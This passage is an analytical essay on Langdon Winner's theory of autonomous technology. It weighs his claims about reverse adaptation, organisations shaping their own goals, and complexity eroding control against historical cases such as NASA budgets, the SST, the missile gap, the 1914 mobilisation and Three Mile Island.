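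People may lose sight of a value without noticing. Nguyen describes academics who still say they care about truth and wisdom but judge each article by how often others cite it. Asking them about their values would not reveal the change. It would be more informative to see what they do when citations and wisdom conflict and nobody is rewarding them for citations.

A few experiments have tested the effects of measurement without a reward. In 2016 the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin reported that people who could see a count of their own walking or colouring did more of it but enjoyed it less. *Educational Measurement* describes another study, in which voters saw a bigger difference in quality between strong and weak schools when the results came as letter grades than when they came as the percentage of proficient pupils. Both studies suggest that a measure can affect people who have nothing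 to gain from it, although neither shows a lasting change in what people value.

Nguyen also explains why choosing a better measure may not be enough. In medieval England a "hide" was the amount of land that would support a family, so it was larger where the soil was poor. Only people who knew the area could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so it is less informative about how well a family can live, but a distant official can add up acres much more easily. Large institutions need measures like this that nobody can adjust to local circumstances, but the same inflexibility makes them poor guides for a person's own life.

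### Sour grapes and learning

One objection is that human wants have always depended on what was available. Nobody in medieval England wanted tea, for example, because it was unknown there. If every aim grows out of existing means, reverse adaptation is part of being human, and there is no original set of wants that technology could have displaced.

People do get many of their values from parents, friends and institutions, as Nguyen accepts. But where an aim came from matters less than whether the person can use it to judge the means. Someone who learned to love music from the radio has gained a reason to complain when it plays too little of what they love. A reader who has come to want only speed can no longer fault a speed-reading course for anything except being too slow.

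In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster argues that people sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have, through a process they do not notice. He calls the result an adaptive preference and illustrates it with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He distinguishes this process from deliberately changing one's desires, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning through experience. To tell adaptation from learning, he suggests looking at what happens when the old options return. Suppose someone moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer it. If they move back and soon prefer the country again, their preference was following their circumstances. If they still prefer the city, their preference probably came from what they learned by living in both places.

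This test can be hard to carry out once a technology is difficult to reverse, because a town that has torn up its tram lines cannot easily offer trams again. But governments can sometimes arrange a trial. In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial that charged drivers to enter and leave the city centre. Polls beforehand had shown a majority against the charge, but traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and opinion improved. The trial ended on 31 July, and in September the city's voters narrowly chose to bring the charge back. If they had merely resigned themselves to something unavoidable, they would have had little reason to vote for it once it was gone. Several surrounding towns held their own votes and opposed the charge, so people's interests mattered as well as what they had learned from the trial.

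Elster's account does not fit the Fitbit couple, who had lost no options and could have taken the devices off. Nguyen offers a better test for this case, which is whether people adjust an aim when living by it goes badly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance on the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. The scale had got him started, but he revised his aim and began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them gracefully, which he enjoyed. Someone who keeps chasing a step count while their knees get worse is no longer learning from experience, even if they bought the device freely.

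A change in people's aims is therefore more likely to reflect learning if they have tried the alternatives and could change their minds again. It looks more like a loss of control if they want whatever the system supplies, and neither bad results nor a real alternative would make them reconsider. Many cases will fall between the two, and people may move from the first to the second as they forget the alternatives.

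Having taught before KIRIS existed, the Kentucky teachers of 1996 had a basis for comparison that teachers who start their careers under a test lack. A measure can gain acceptance through familiarity even when, like NAEP, it has no stakes for schools. NAEP's definition of a "proficient" pupil was controversial throughout the 1990s, but *Educational Measurement* quotes an official 2017 evaluation that found the levels had acquired "reasonableness by virtue of familiarity". This may mean that people have learned how to interpret a rough measure, or that they have forgotten the objections to it. One way to find out would be to ask them what the measure leaves out.

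## How large technical systems secure their own purposes

Reverse adaptation can also change an organisation's goals, and then it may affect far more people. A clerk who comes to judge holidays by their efficiency has worse holidays, but managers who can shape the goals that their electricity company or space agency is supposed to serve may influence how a whole country spends its money. Winner thought the idea of autonomous technology was most precise when it described organisations shaping their own goals in this way.

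Winner describes "the system" as seeking, controlling or discovering things, but explains that he means large combinations of machines and people, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking". The system's managers, engineers and officials therefore do the things he attributes to it.

### From size to control over goals

Winner's argument begins with the size of technical systems. A company that wants to build a new airliner must spend money for years before it sells one. It depends on an engine maker, an aluminium supplier, airports with long enough runways, and airlines that will still want the aircraft. Unlike a carpenter, it can't change the design within a week if a customer has second thoughts. Its dependence on others creates uncertainty, which its planners try to reduce. They may sign a ten-year contract for aluminium, buy the engine maker, or persuade the government to lengthen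 the runways. Each step gives the company more control over something outside it.

Other people can still change what the aircraft is for. Airlines may decide that they want smaller planes, or voters that they want less noise. Winner accepts that people set up every technical system for some purpose. But once the planners have secured everything else, such a change would threaten the whole plan. The planners may then treat the purpose as one more supply to secure, by persuading airlines and voters to want what the factory is ready to build.

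Winner says such an organisation flagrantly violates rationality in the sense of fitting means to ends, but is a model of rationality in the sense of arranging technical parts in an effective order. He adds that critics find it hard to object because people imagine technology as a road that leads only forward or backward, so anyone who would interfere with the planning of large systems seems to want to go back to the Stone Age.

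The argument is weakest where it moves from controlling suppliers to controlling purposes. A company can secure aluminium by contract but not public opinion, and it may want control without having it. Winner tries to support this step by describing five patterns of behaviour. He claims that they will become more important as large systems spread, not that they are universal or always wrong.

### Five patterns

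The most familiar pattern is control of the market. Winner takes his account from Galbraith, who described how a firm can buy its suppliers or outlets, grow so large that smaller firms must accept its prices, or sign long contracts, preferably with the government. General Motors and U.S. Steel were among Galbraith's examples, and Winner thought the belief that the market could control such firms was nostalgic. But American buyers were already turning to Japanese cars and foreign steel. General Motors, which had sold about half the new cars in the United States in the early 1960s, went bankrupt in 2009.

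Firms also influence the politicians and officials who regulate them. Winner cited the railways, oil companies, drug producers and utilities. The political scientist Grant McConnell, and later the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, had found that regulated firms often dominated the commissions meant to supervise them. Winner thought the best examples were public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways and could largely write its own instructions.

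An organisation that has achieved its goal may look for a new mission. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of short-runway aircraft, and expeditions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter. Winner thought each proposal rested on the same argument, that the country must not break up its aerospace team. He saw similar reasoning in the aircraft industry. The firms need contracts, and Los Angeles and Seattle need the firms, so people conclude that the nation needs the aircraft. He hypothesised that if people consider a system important to society, and it needs a new purpose to survive, they will support that purpose whatever its objective value.

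Firms can also create the needs they serve, through advertising and product design. Mumford's "magnificent bribe" works by giving people things they want, and Winner likewise refuses to call these wants false. Someone who insists on having an automatic garage door really does want one. Winner objects that people want it largely because a manufacturer needed them to. He accepts that wants have always depended on what was available, but argues that nobody had ever stimulated them so deliberately. Such efforts can still fail. Ford promoted its Edsel heavily in 1957 and dropped it two years later because too few people bought it.

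In the last pattern, a system justifies its expansion by discovering a crisis, either a threat such as a foreign army or a shortage such as a lack of fuel. Officials choose facts that favour expansion, though Winner doesn't accuse the organisations of lying, and outsiders lack the information to ask what other remedies exist. Two rival defence establishments can each justify their growth by citing the other as a threat.

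### Selling electricity during a shortage

In the 1950s and 1960s, electricity companies joined the manufacturers of electrical goods in promoting the all-electric home. By the mid-1970s, according to Winner, they were spending millions to advertise luxury appliances while warning of an "energy crisis". He calls this combination of creating needs and announcing a crisis "double reverse adaptation". A household that believed both messages would buy more appliances and then accept that the country needed more power stations.

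In December 1973, during the oil embargo, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity companies to stop all advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. It extended the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased. One of the companies, Central Hudson Gas & Electric, sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban violated the company's freedom of speech. The lawsuit supports Winner's account of what the companies wanted. But the commission had noticed the contradiction and banned the advertisements for more than six years, which a regulator under the companies' control would have been unlikely to do.

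### The test Winner did not run

Winner suggested testing his theory by working out how much of the federal budget, or of annual consumer spending, fits his account and how much fits the ordinary picture, in which people choose a goal and then find the means. He said such a test mattered but was not his present purpose.

The full test would be difficult because accounts record what an agency spent, but not whether its own officials thought of the goal. The budget can still show whether the organisations Winner named were able to protect their funding. The percentages of federal spending in the table come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, which list earlier spending under the names of later departments.

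| Fiscal year | NASA | Defense (military) | Corps of Engineers | Health and Human Services plus Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.9 | 16.7 |
| 1966 | 4.4 | 42.1 | 0.9 | 19.6 |
| 1970 | 1.9 | 41.0 | 0.6 | 24.3 |
| 1975 | 1.0 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 31.1 |

In the decade before Winner's book, NASA, the armed forces and the Corps of Engineers all lost shares of federal spending to pensions, health care and welfare. A defender of Winner could describe some of the health spending as the project of a technical system, since it paid for hospitals and their machines, but retirement pensions are much harder to describe that way.

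NASA's share fell most strikingly, from a peak of 4.4 per cent in 1966 to 2.3 per cent in the fiscal year that ended in June 1969, a few weeks before the first Moon landing. Some of this decline was natural, because the agency had finished developing its rockets. But the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* shows that its funding also fell in absolute terms. Its annual budget authority, the amount Congress allowed it to commit, dropped from $5.25 billion in 1965 to $3.75 billion in 1970, despite inflation.

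NASA's officials and contractors found a new mission that kept the agency alive, but at well below its former size. In 1969 its leaders hoped for a shuttle, a space station, a lunar base and a flight to Mars. President Nixon approved only the shuttle, in January 1972. The historian John Logsdon has found that the decision was influenced by aerospace jobs in California, a state Nixon wanted to win that November. Winner described this kind of reasoning. NASA's share of the federal budget still fell to 1.0 per cent by 1975 and stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 per cent for the next two decades.

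### An airliner that Congress cancelled

Winner also listed the American supersonic transport as a project that serves its builders' needs. The programme's beginnings fit his description well. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists who advise governments, President Kennedy announced it in 1963, just after Pan American had taken options on six Concordes, the rival British and French aircraft. His speech, given at the Air Force Academy, also reassured the Air Force that work on large supersonic aircraft would continue, although he had recently cancelled one of its own projects.

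By 1971 the SST had powerful support. HistoryNet reports that 26 airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft, and that supporters thought it foolish to stop after spending a billion dollars. According to American Heritage, they also argued that the SST would help the balance of payments and preserve the country's technological lead. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* says that Nixon personally lobbied senators until the vote.

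The House of Representatives still voted to end the project's funding, by 215 to 204 on 18 March 1971, and the Senate agreed six days later by 51 to 46. When the administration tried to revive the SST in May, the Senate refused by 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). Although Seattle needed the aircraft, Congress did not conclude that the nation did. HistoryLink says the cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs and deepened a recession in the aerospace industry.

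One reason was that the SST's promoters were not the only people with information about it. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a White House review of the project, testified against it. The Senate debate was mainly about whether the aircraft would make money, which outsiders could investigate for themselves. *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper editorial published after the Senate vote, remarked that economists and ecologists had for once been on the same side.

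American Heritage suggests that the arguments for the SST might have prevailed if the project had been further along, with more money and jobs at stake. The history of Concorde supports this. Britain and France had signed a treaty in 1962 that gave neither a way out, and when the British government wanted to withdraw two years later, it could not easily do so. By the time Congress voted on the SST, Concorde had been flying for two years. The two governments went on to build twenty, of which airlines flew only fourteen. Concorde's survival was partly due to momentum, in Hughes's sense, but it also fits Winner's hypothesis that people will support a project because its builders need it.

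Congress was not consistent. In August 1971 it rescued Lockheed, another aircraft maker, with a loan guarantee of up to $250 million. The measure passed by three votes in the House and one in the Senate. That year's decisions are hard to reconcile with a theory that predicts either steady support for aerospace firms or firm control over them.

### The missile gap

Winner's account of threats is better supported. He says that when Congress loses interest in new weapons, the Defense Department can produce intelligence of a "gap" that those weapons would fill. The best-known example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States.

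The U.S. Department of State's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* reproduces a secret estimate from early 1960 in which American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they lowered their estimate of the existing force to 10 to 25 launchers, according to the department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, says there were only four missiles.

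The armed services disagreed in ways that matched their interests. The Army and the Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought that the Soviet Union would have about 140 missiles on launchers in 1961. The Air Force expected 185, rising to 880 by 1964. It also predicted 200 Soviet heavy bombers in mid-1963, while the Army predicted 75. In September 1961 the Air Force still believed that there had been about 50 missile launchers that summer, and gave aggressive Soviet foreign policy as one reason. According to Day, its analysts insisted that many missiles could be in areas that American spy planes had not photographed, and that the United States therefore needed many of its own.

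All of this could have happened without anyone lying, and it closely resembles the selective reading of evidence that Winner describes. But the Air Force could not control the information, and rivalry between the services gave politicians a choice of estimates. According to a history released by the U.S. Department of Defense, a group drawn from all three services, the CIA and the National Security Agency concluded in April 1960 that the Soviet Union had only one operational site, its test range at Tyuratam.

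People outside the military also promoted the idea of a missile gap. Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they didn't have, and Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 against an administration that doubted it existed. The September 1961 estimate confirmed earlier figures for medium-range missiles, so the agencies had not exaggerated everything.

Discovering the mistake did not undo its effects. Gresham, in an article for the Warfare History Network, says that the head of the Strategic Air Command was pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the government eventually built. Even the smaller number may have been more than the government thought it needed. According to the journalist David Halberstam, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed that 450 would be enough, but told Kennedy that 950 was the fewest he could propose to Congress without a political disaster.

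These cases are few and famous, so they can't show how often Winner's patterns occur. NASA's shrinking budget and the cancelled SST count against his hypothesis about new missions, at least if it predicts that organisations will usually get what they ask for. The missile gap fits his account of threats, although independent evidence showed within a few years that the gap didn't exist.

### Does technology add anything?

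Economists already had simpler explanations for much of this behaviour. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, an idea now known as regulatory capture. That same year William Niskanen argued that officials try to maximise their budgets. Neither theory depends on large machines, and Stigler applied his to the licensing of occupations, including barbers.

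Organisations can also seek a new mission without a large technical system. The American charity that funded the polio vaccine, now called the March of Dimes, kept its organisation and volunteers after the vaccine succeeded in 1955, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. Electricity companies also had an ordinary financial reason to expand. American regulators generally let them earn a fixed percentage on the money they had invested, so building another power station could raise their permitted profit.

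Winner's best answer is that his theory supplements explanations based on self-interest. Self-interest explains why Boeing wants a contract, but not why people who gain nothing from a technical system, or who dislike those who run it, may vote to support it. Winner thinks they do so because they have come to depend on it. He therefore redefines technocracy, which usually means rule by experts, as a condition in which existing technical systems leave politicians little to decide. The politicians need no technical training, since any senator can understand that a power shortage will close factories.

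The collapse of Penn Central illustrates this better than Winner's own examples. It was the largest railway in the north-eastern United States when it went bankrupt in 1970, and factories and power stations across the region relied on its freight trains. Two Republican presidents, neither of whom favoured state ownership, signed the laws that created Conrail, a government-funded company that took over the lines in 1976. Barbers could not have won such help by threatening to close, even if they had captured their regulators, because other industries do not depend on them.

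Dependence also explains why NASA and the SST did worse. Outside the aerospace industry, hardly anyone's daily life would have changed if either had disappeared. Winner's hypothesis becomes circular if the only evidence that people consider a system important is that they support it. The hypothesis is much easier to test if one first asks what would stop working without the system, and then checks whether politicians with different aims make the same decision about it.

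Winner goes further and says that much the same steps will follow "no matter who is in a position of control". This was not true of the SST, which would have survived the House vote in March if six members had changed sides. It also does not fit his story about Lockheed, which had paid millions in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands. Winner observes that earlier debates in those countries had made the aircraft purchases look like a free public choice. But Lockheed would not have needed to bribe anyone if the governments had been bound to buy its aircraft whoever was in power.

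Winner's main evidence for the stronger claim comes from the Soviet Union. In 1917 Lenin wrote that workers would take turns supervising production. The following year he called for the Taylor system, an American method of analysing and standardising workers' movements. He expected workers' control and industrial efficiency to go together. Winner argues that the Soviet government achieved industrial growth and military strength but failed to give workers control, partly because of the discipline its technology required. He says it would be absurd to treat this discipline as the whole explanation.

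He was right to be careful, because Soviet leaders also suppressed independent trade unions, which industrial machinery did not require. From 1950 Yugoslavia gave elected workers' councils formal authority over factories with similar equipment. Managers often dominated the councils, which partly supports Winner, but workers did gain a say in how their factories distributed income. Industrial machinery made workers' control difficult but did not determine how much control workers had.

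### Why Winner expected no single controlling state

Ellul thought large technical systems would eventually come under one authority. He argued that they need coordination that only the state can provide, so the state becomes the planner of the whole society.

Winner agrees with Ellul that systems grow and connect, but thinks Ellul drew the wrong conclusion. Managers extend an organisation's control so that it doesn't have to depend on outsiders. A state that coordinated everything would be the most dangerous outsider, because it could change the organisation's budget, customers or purpose. Before complete integration could happen, several large organisations would have good reasons to resist it and enough power to do so. In Winner's view, they would ask the state for money and favourable rules while keeping control of their own affairs.

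Winner did not share the optimism of some other critics of centralisation. Researchers had found that departments often keep information to themselves and frustrate orders from the top, and a few writers concluded that democracy was inevitable. Winner joked that such theorists would have invented "the self-storming Bastille" if they had been present at the French Revolution. He argued that most powerful organisations were still hierarchies, and that a country run by several of them would not be democratic just because they disagreed.

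The rivalry between the American armed services and the decision of Texas utilities to stay out of the national grid both fit his prediction. But governments can also defeat a large system without absorbing it. After the Justice Department sued AT&T for monopoly, the company agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and it did so in 1984.

The Soviet Union ought to have been Ellul's best example, because its government tried to plan the whole economy. Yet its industrial ministries could not rely on one another for supplies, so many set up their own workshops to make parts that other ministries already produced. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev abolished most of these ministries and handed their factories to regional councils, partly to end this duplication. The councils favoured factories in their own regions, and in 1965 Khrushchev's successors brought the ministries back.

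## How complexity weakens understanding and control

Besides dealing with rivalry between ministries, Soviet planners could not know what every factory needed and was able to make. Winner thinks people in every industrial society have a similarly incomplete understanding of the technology they live with. This contradicts the old idea that people understand best what they have made. Thomas Hobbes thought geometry was certain because people draw its lines and figures themselves, and that they could understand a state equally well because they make that too. But when millions of people each make a small piece of something, perhaps none of them understands the whole.

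### What specialists know and what machines hide

The writer Arthur Koestler called the educated modern person an "urban barbarian", who turns on taps and lights without caring how they work. Winner agreed with the description but didn't blame people for it, because nobody has time to learn more than a fraction of how a city works. Engineers divide a problem into parts and combine the results. The public receives the finished product without the specialists' knowledge behind it.

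Winner calls the result *manifest complexity*, meaning that a society has more connections between its parts than anyone can grasp. *Concealed complexity* arises when electronic devices take over connections that people used to handle. In the 1970s, for example, banks and travel agents were moving work from clerks to computers. A bank manager who refuses a loan has to give some answer when the customer asks why, but if a computer applies the rule, the clerk at the counter may know only that the loan was refused.

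People therefore take a lot on trust. Winner calls their understanding "basically religious rather than scientific", which is too strong. Trust is reasonable as long as somebody is checking and people would hear about a failure, as they do when a plane crashes.

Winner argues that people can do more than ever with the systems around them but have no say in how those systems work. He is answering the view that ignorance is liberating because it leaves time for other things. Some people hoped that a new science would reunite specialized knowledge. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy proposed a general systems theory to find mathematical laws common to physics, biology and society, but he later complained that it had become another specialty.

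### From not understanding to not steering

Winner moves quickly from the claim that people don't understand their technology to the claim that they can't direct it. The steps in between are easier to see in a small example. Suppose a town council owns a water company. The councillors can't inspect the pipes, so they rely on the company's annual report, which gives the number of repairs. If the leaks are getting worse despite the repairs, the report won't show it. One councillor suspects this and proposes replacing the oldest pipes. The company's engineers reply that this is technically impossible, and since none of the councillors can tell whether the engineers are right, the council approves the old plan for another year.

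An outside inspector who measured the leaks would interrupt this sequence, as would an independent engineer who examined the claim of impossibility. People lose control through ignorance mainly when they have no second source of information or no ready alternative. Winner's two main cases come from war, and each shows a different part of the process.

### The Kaiser's order

On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise. The army planned to defeat France first, by way of Belgium, and then attack Russia. Winner takes his account from Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* (1962). Tuchman reports that a single army corps needed 6,010 railway wagons, plus as many again for its supplies, and that there were forty corps.

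Later that day the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France neutral. The Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that it could not be done, because nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. Winner concludes that the Kaiser had set off a system of warfare that was "unstoppable even by his imperial command."

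Tuchman herself thought Moltke was wrong. In a passage reproduced on the website Weapons and Warfare, she says the General Staff had an alternative plan for attacking Russia, which it had revised every year until 1913. Hermann von Staab, the general in charge of the railways, learned of Moltke's answer after the war and was so offended that he wrote a book to refute it. According to Tuchman, he showed that he could have had four of the seven western armies in the east by 15 August. A reader quoted on the same website went back to Staab's book and found its argument more general than she suggests and not based on the details of the eastern plan. Winner mentions evidence against Moltke but says it would have been no comfort to the Kaiser.

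Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, explains that Moltke cancelled the eastern plan in 1913, which in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without attacking France first. Germany's political leaders had explicitly approved the army's operational planning. Moltke may have been largely right that an immediate move east would cause chaos, but he had helped to create that problem by cancelling the plan the year before.

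The Kaiser was also able to halt the army, even if he couldn't redirect it. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he insisted that no troops enter Luxembourg until he had heard from King George V, who made clear that there had been a misunderstanding. The Kaiser then told Moltke to do as he wanted. DW's *Helmuth von Moltke* says instead that Moltke reversed the order, but Moltke himself recalled that the Kaiser released him. One small German unit had already occupied a railway station just inside Luxembourg, and a second party drove there to tell it there had been a mistake.

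Later historians also doubt that timetables pushed Europe into war. Herwig, in *Let Slip the Dogs of War*, says that no government deciding for war mentioned an inexorable military timetable, even in passing. Hamilton and Herwig, in *War Planning 1914*, attribute the war to decisions by small groups of leaders who thought their countries were under threat. In the debate *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Trachtenberg doubts that military pressures overwhelmed a peace process that would otherwise have worked, since the continental governments had hardly considered what a settlement might contain. His two critics put more of the blame on Germany, but because of what its leaders wanted rather than because of military pressures.

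Complexity made Moltke's answer persuasive because the Kaiser could not check it himself. According to HistoryNet, Moltke never asked Staab whether the trains could be turned round. The Kaiser could have asked Staab, who might have said that they could.

### Counting bridges in North Vietnam

In the summer of 1966, analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon, studied the American bombing of North Vietnam. They concluded that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South, but increased popular support for the North's government. Winner found their report in the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that newspapers published in 1971.

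The analysts also explained why this had been hard to notice. Military planners assumed that destroying bridges, roads and railways would reduce the flow of supplies and weaken the enemy's will to fight. Intelligence officers were good at counting the bridges, and others assessed the war in the South, but nobody systematically examined how the two were connected. A pilot, a photo interpreter and a general could each do good work while the campaign achieved very little. The analysts said there was no firm basis for knowing whether any feasible amount of bombing would succeed.

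This supports Winner much better than the Kaiser's order does, because the ignorance came from how the Pentagon had divided up the work. But ignorance doesn't explain why the bombing continued. McNamara received the findings that year and, while still defence secretary, told a Senate committee in August 1967 that bombing could not win the war. Generals and senators wanted more of it, President Johnson approved further targets, and the campaign continued until the autumn of 1968. By then the people in charge had been told what was wrong, but they disagreed about whether to believe it or were unwilling to accept the political consequences of stopping.

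The analysts also proposed a barrier of electronic sensors and weapons to stop men and supplies moving south. They expected the North Vietnamese to overcome it eventually, so the Americans would have to keep improving it. Winner wondered whether such a system would put its operators even further out of touch with reality. The Air Force later used sensors to find trucks in Laos and claimed to have destroyed so many that American intelligence agencies heavily discounted its figures.

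### An excuse for everyone

Winner argues that the exceptional circumstances that would excuse a person from blame are routine in large organisations. A driver who injures a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a speeding car, for example, has an excuse. In a large organisation, each person does a small part of the work on someone else's orders and with incomplete information, so almost anyone can offer an excuse when something goes wrong.

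Winner illustrates this with the trial of Lieutenant William Calley, whose soldiers massacred Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968. Calley's lawyers argued that he was an insignificant part of a vast army. His superiors said they couldn't know everything that happened in the field. Being close to the killing and being far from it both served as excuses, and he remarks that in this arrangement "everyone is safe except the victims." Adolf Eichmann, who organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps, similarly told a court in Jerusalem in 1961 that he had been a small cog.

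The Jerusalem judges rejected this excuse and convicted Eichmann, holding that responsibility generally increases with distance from the person who does the killing. Historians have since shown that he was a committed Nazi who often acted on his own initiative, so the excuse was also untrue. Calley's case fits Winner's argument better. A court martial convicted him of murder, but no one else charged over My Lai was found guilty.

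People can also create this kind of ignorance on purpose. Winner discusses "plausible deniability", in which officials arrange in advance not to receive unwelcome information, so that they can truthfully say they did not know. Lawmakers can make this harder. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its former chief executive denied knowing about its false accounts, Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts personally. This gives executives more reason to ask questions, although the accounts are no simpler.

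Responsibility is harder to assign when people's ignorance is genuine. Winner cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said that a programmer might set up an evolving program without understanding its limits, and so would not be fully responsible for what it did. Winner asks who would answer for the harm if such a program proved dangerous, and writers on AI now ask the same question about whole institutions. One possible answer is that people who release a program knowing they can't predict its behaviour are responsible for taking that risk. But Winner sees little use in teaching engineers to think this way if their employers give them no chance to act on it.

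### Muddling through

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought it was a mistake to want anyone to understand the whole. He argued that no official could list all of society's values and compare every policy against them, so officials instead make small changes to existing policies and see what happens. An agency can safely neglect a value if another agency looks after it. For example, a roads department can plan a route without thinking about birds, as long as a conservation agency will object if the route crosses a marsh. The two agencies then bargain, and the result may reflect more interests than a single planner could have considered.

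This is a serious objection to Winner because, if it is right, society could be just as he describes without that being a problem. Winner replies that Lindblom has not explained why so many separate bargains should add up to something good. He compares the theory to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", by which people who pursue their own gain often benefit everyone. The hand might equally be malevolent, and Winner thinks it has been in modern cities, where planners have added one improvement after another and ended up with congestion and disorder. He also suspects that a society could become so complex, or change so quickly, that bargaining no longer corrects its mistakes.

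The reply would be stronger if Winner had said where that point lies. Lindblom's method works well when harm appears while a change is still small and someone is ready to complain about it. If the conservation agency sees the marsh drying out after the first mile of road, the builders can still change the route. Neither condition held when the Skolt Sami took up snowmobiles. Lindblom became less confident that every interest has an effective defender. In *Politics and Markets*, published in the same year as Winner's book, he argued that business has a privileged position in democratic politics because governments depend on it for jobs and investment.

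### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more exact account of when complexity is dangerous in *Normal Accidents* (1984). One of his main cases was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out when the valve received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

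Perrow identified two properties that make such accidents likely. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not expect and its operators cannot see. In a system with *tight coupling*, each event quickly causes the next, leaving little time or spare capacity to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a confused timetable may disrupt a week of teaching without threatening the whole institution. A nuclear power station has both properties, and Perrow called serious accidents there "normal" because he thought they were inevitable in the long run, even if they were rare.

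Perrow also thought the obvious remedies conflict. Operators need freedom to respond to problems nobody at headquarters foresaw, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions exactly. More safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. He concluded that people should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

From the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow considered so difficult: air traffic control, a nuclear power station and aircraft carriers. One of the group's leaders, Todd La Porte, was a political scientist who had edited a book on social complexity to which Winner contributed. On a carrier, jets land about a minute apart on a moving deck, and many of the crew are very young and leave within a few years. Hardly anyone can understand the whole ship, yet serious accidents are rare.

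The researchers found that several people watch each landing, and that even a junior sailor can stop it. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, which is one way to avoid the conflict Perrow described. Officers also reward people for admitting mistakes. One sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The planes in the air went to bases on land until the crew found it, and the sailor received a commendation.

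The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He expected the record to support the Berkeley group but concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth. In one of his examples, the Air Force kept a bomber flying near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could report whether the base still existed if communications failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If one of the bombs had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders might have mistaken it for the start of a Soviet attack.

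Perrow and La Porte disagreed less than this suggests. Perrow asked whether some systems will eventually fail, while La Porte's group studied how people make failure rare and did not claim that they could prevent it entirely. The carriers also have advantages that many organisations lack. Their crews practise the same operation thousands of times and see at once when it goes wrong, and the Navy pays for enough people to watch one another. These conditions suggest that complexity does most harm when people discover their mistakes late or not at all.

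Reliability is also narrower than the control Winner had in mind. Navy carriers launched many of the raids on North Vietnam, and their crews could land every aircraft safely without anyone on board being able to tell whether the bombing was achieving its purpose.

### Sleepwalking through legislation

Winner says most reformers treat technology as something that needs legislation, so they try to predict its risks, estimate its costs and share them out fairly. He argues that technology is itself a kind of legislation, because it settles how people live. A motorway through the middle of a city can determine which children walk to school as firmly as a by-law could. But a council has to debate and publish a by-law, whereas people may treat the motorway's effect on children as a detail of traffic engineering.

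Winner describes people's attitude to technology as "somnambulism (rather than determinism)". Sleepwalkers act without noticing what they are doing, but they can wake up, whereas if determinism were true, the outcome would be the same however attentive people were. He compares his contemporaries to the delegates at the American constitutional convention in Philadelphia in 1787, had they slept through it.

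Winner finds the same idea in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In the novel, unlike most of the films, Victor Frankenstein runs away from his creature on the night he brings it to life. The creature is harmless at first and becomes violent after Victor and everyone else have rejected it. Winner thinks the story is about people who make something powerful and then neglect to find a place for it in human life.

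Winner's description of people as sleepwalkers does not fit easily with what he says about complexity. If people are sleepwalking, they only need to pay attention, but attention would not be enough for people who are unable to understand the technology around them. If both descriptions are partly true, people need to pay more attention, and they need technologies they can understand when they do.

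Winner proposes rules for new technology to help with this. He suggests that non-experts should be able to understand it, that people should be able to change it, and that they should prefer technologies that make them less dependent. He also wants the people it will affect to take part in its design. The rule that people should be able to change a technology is the easiest to defend. The German army would have had more flexibility in 1914 if Moltke had kept the eastern plan up to date. The rule that non-experts should be able to understand it is harder to defend. Few people who received the smallpox vaccine could have explained how it worked, but it helped to eradicate the disease, after which hardly anyone needed the vaccine. Applied strictly, this rule would have counted against the vaccine, even though it did very well at reducing dependence.

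### Disconnecting things to learn what they do

Winner admits that his rules sound utopian, because existing technologies occupy the available space and nobody has much idea how to build the alternatives. He therefore proposes a way of finding out, which he calls "epistemological Luddism" after the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. A group would agree to disconnect a technology for a time and study what happens, without breaking anything or putting lives at risk. For example, a few families who gave up their cars for a month would find out which journeys they missed and which they were glad to avoid. They could then decide whether to go back to driving as before.

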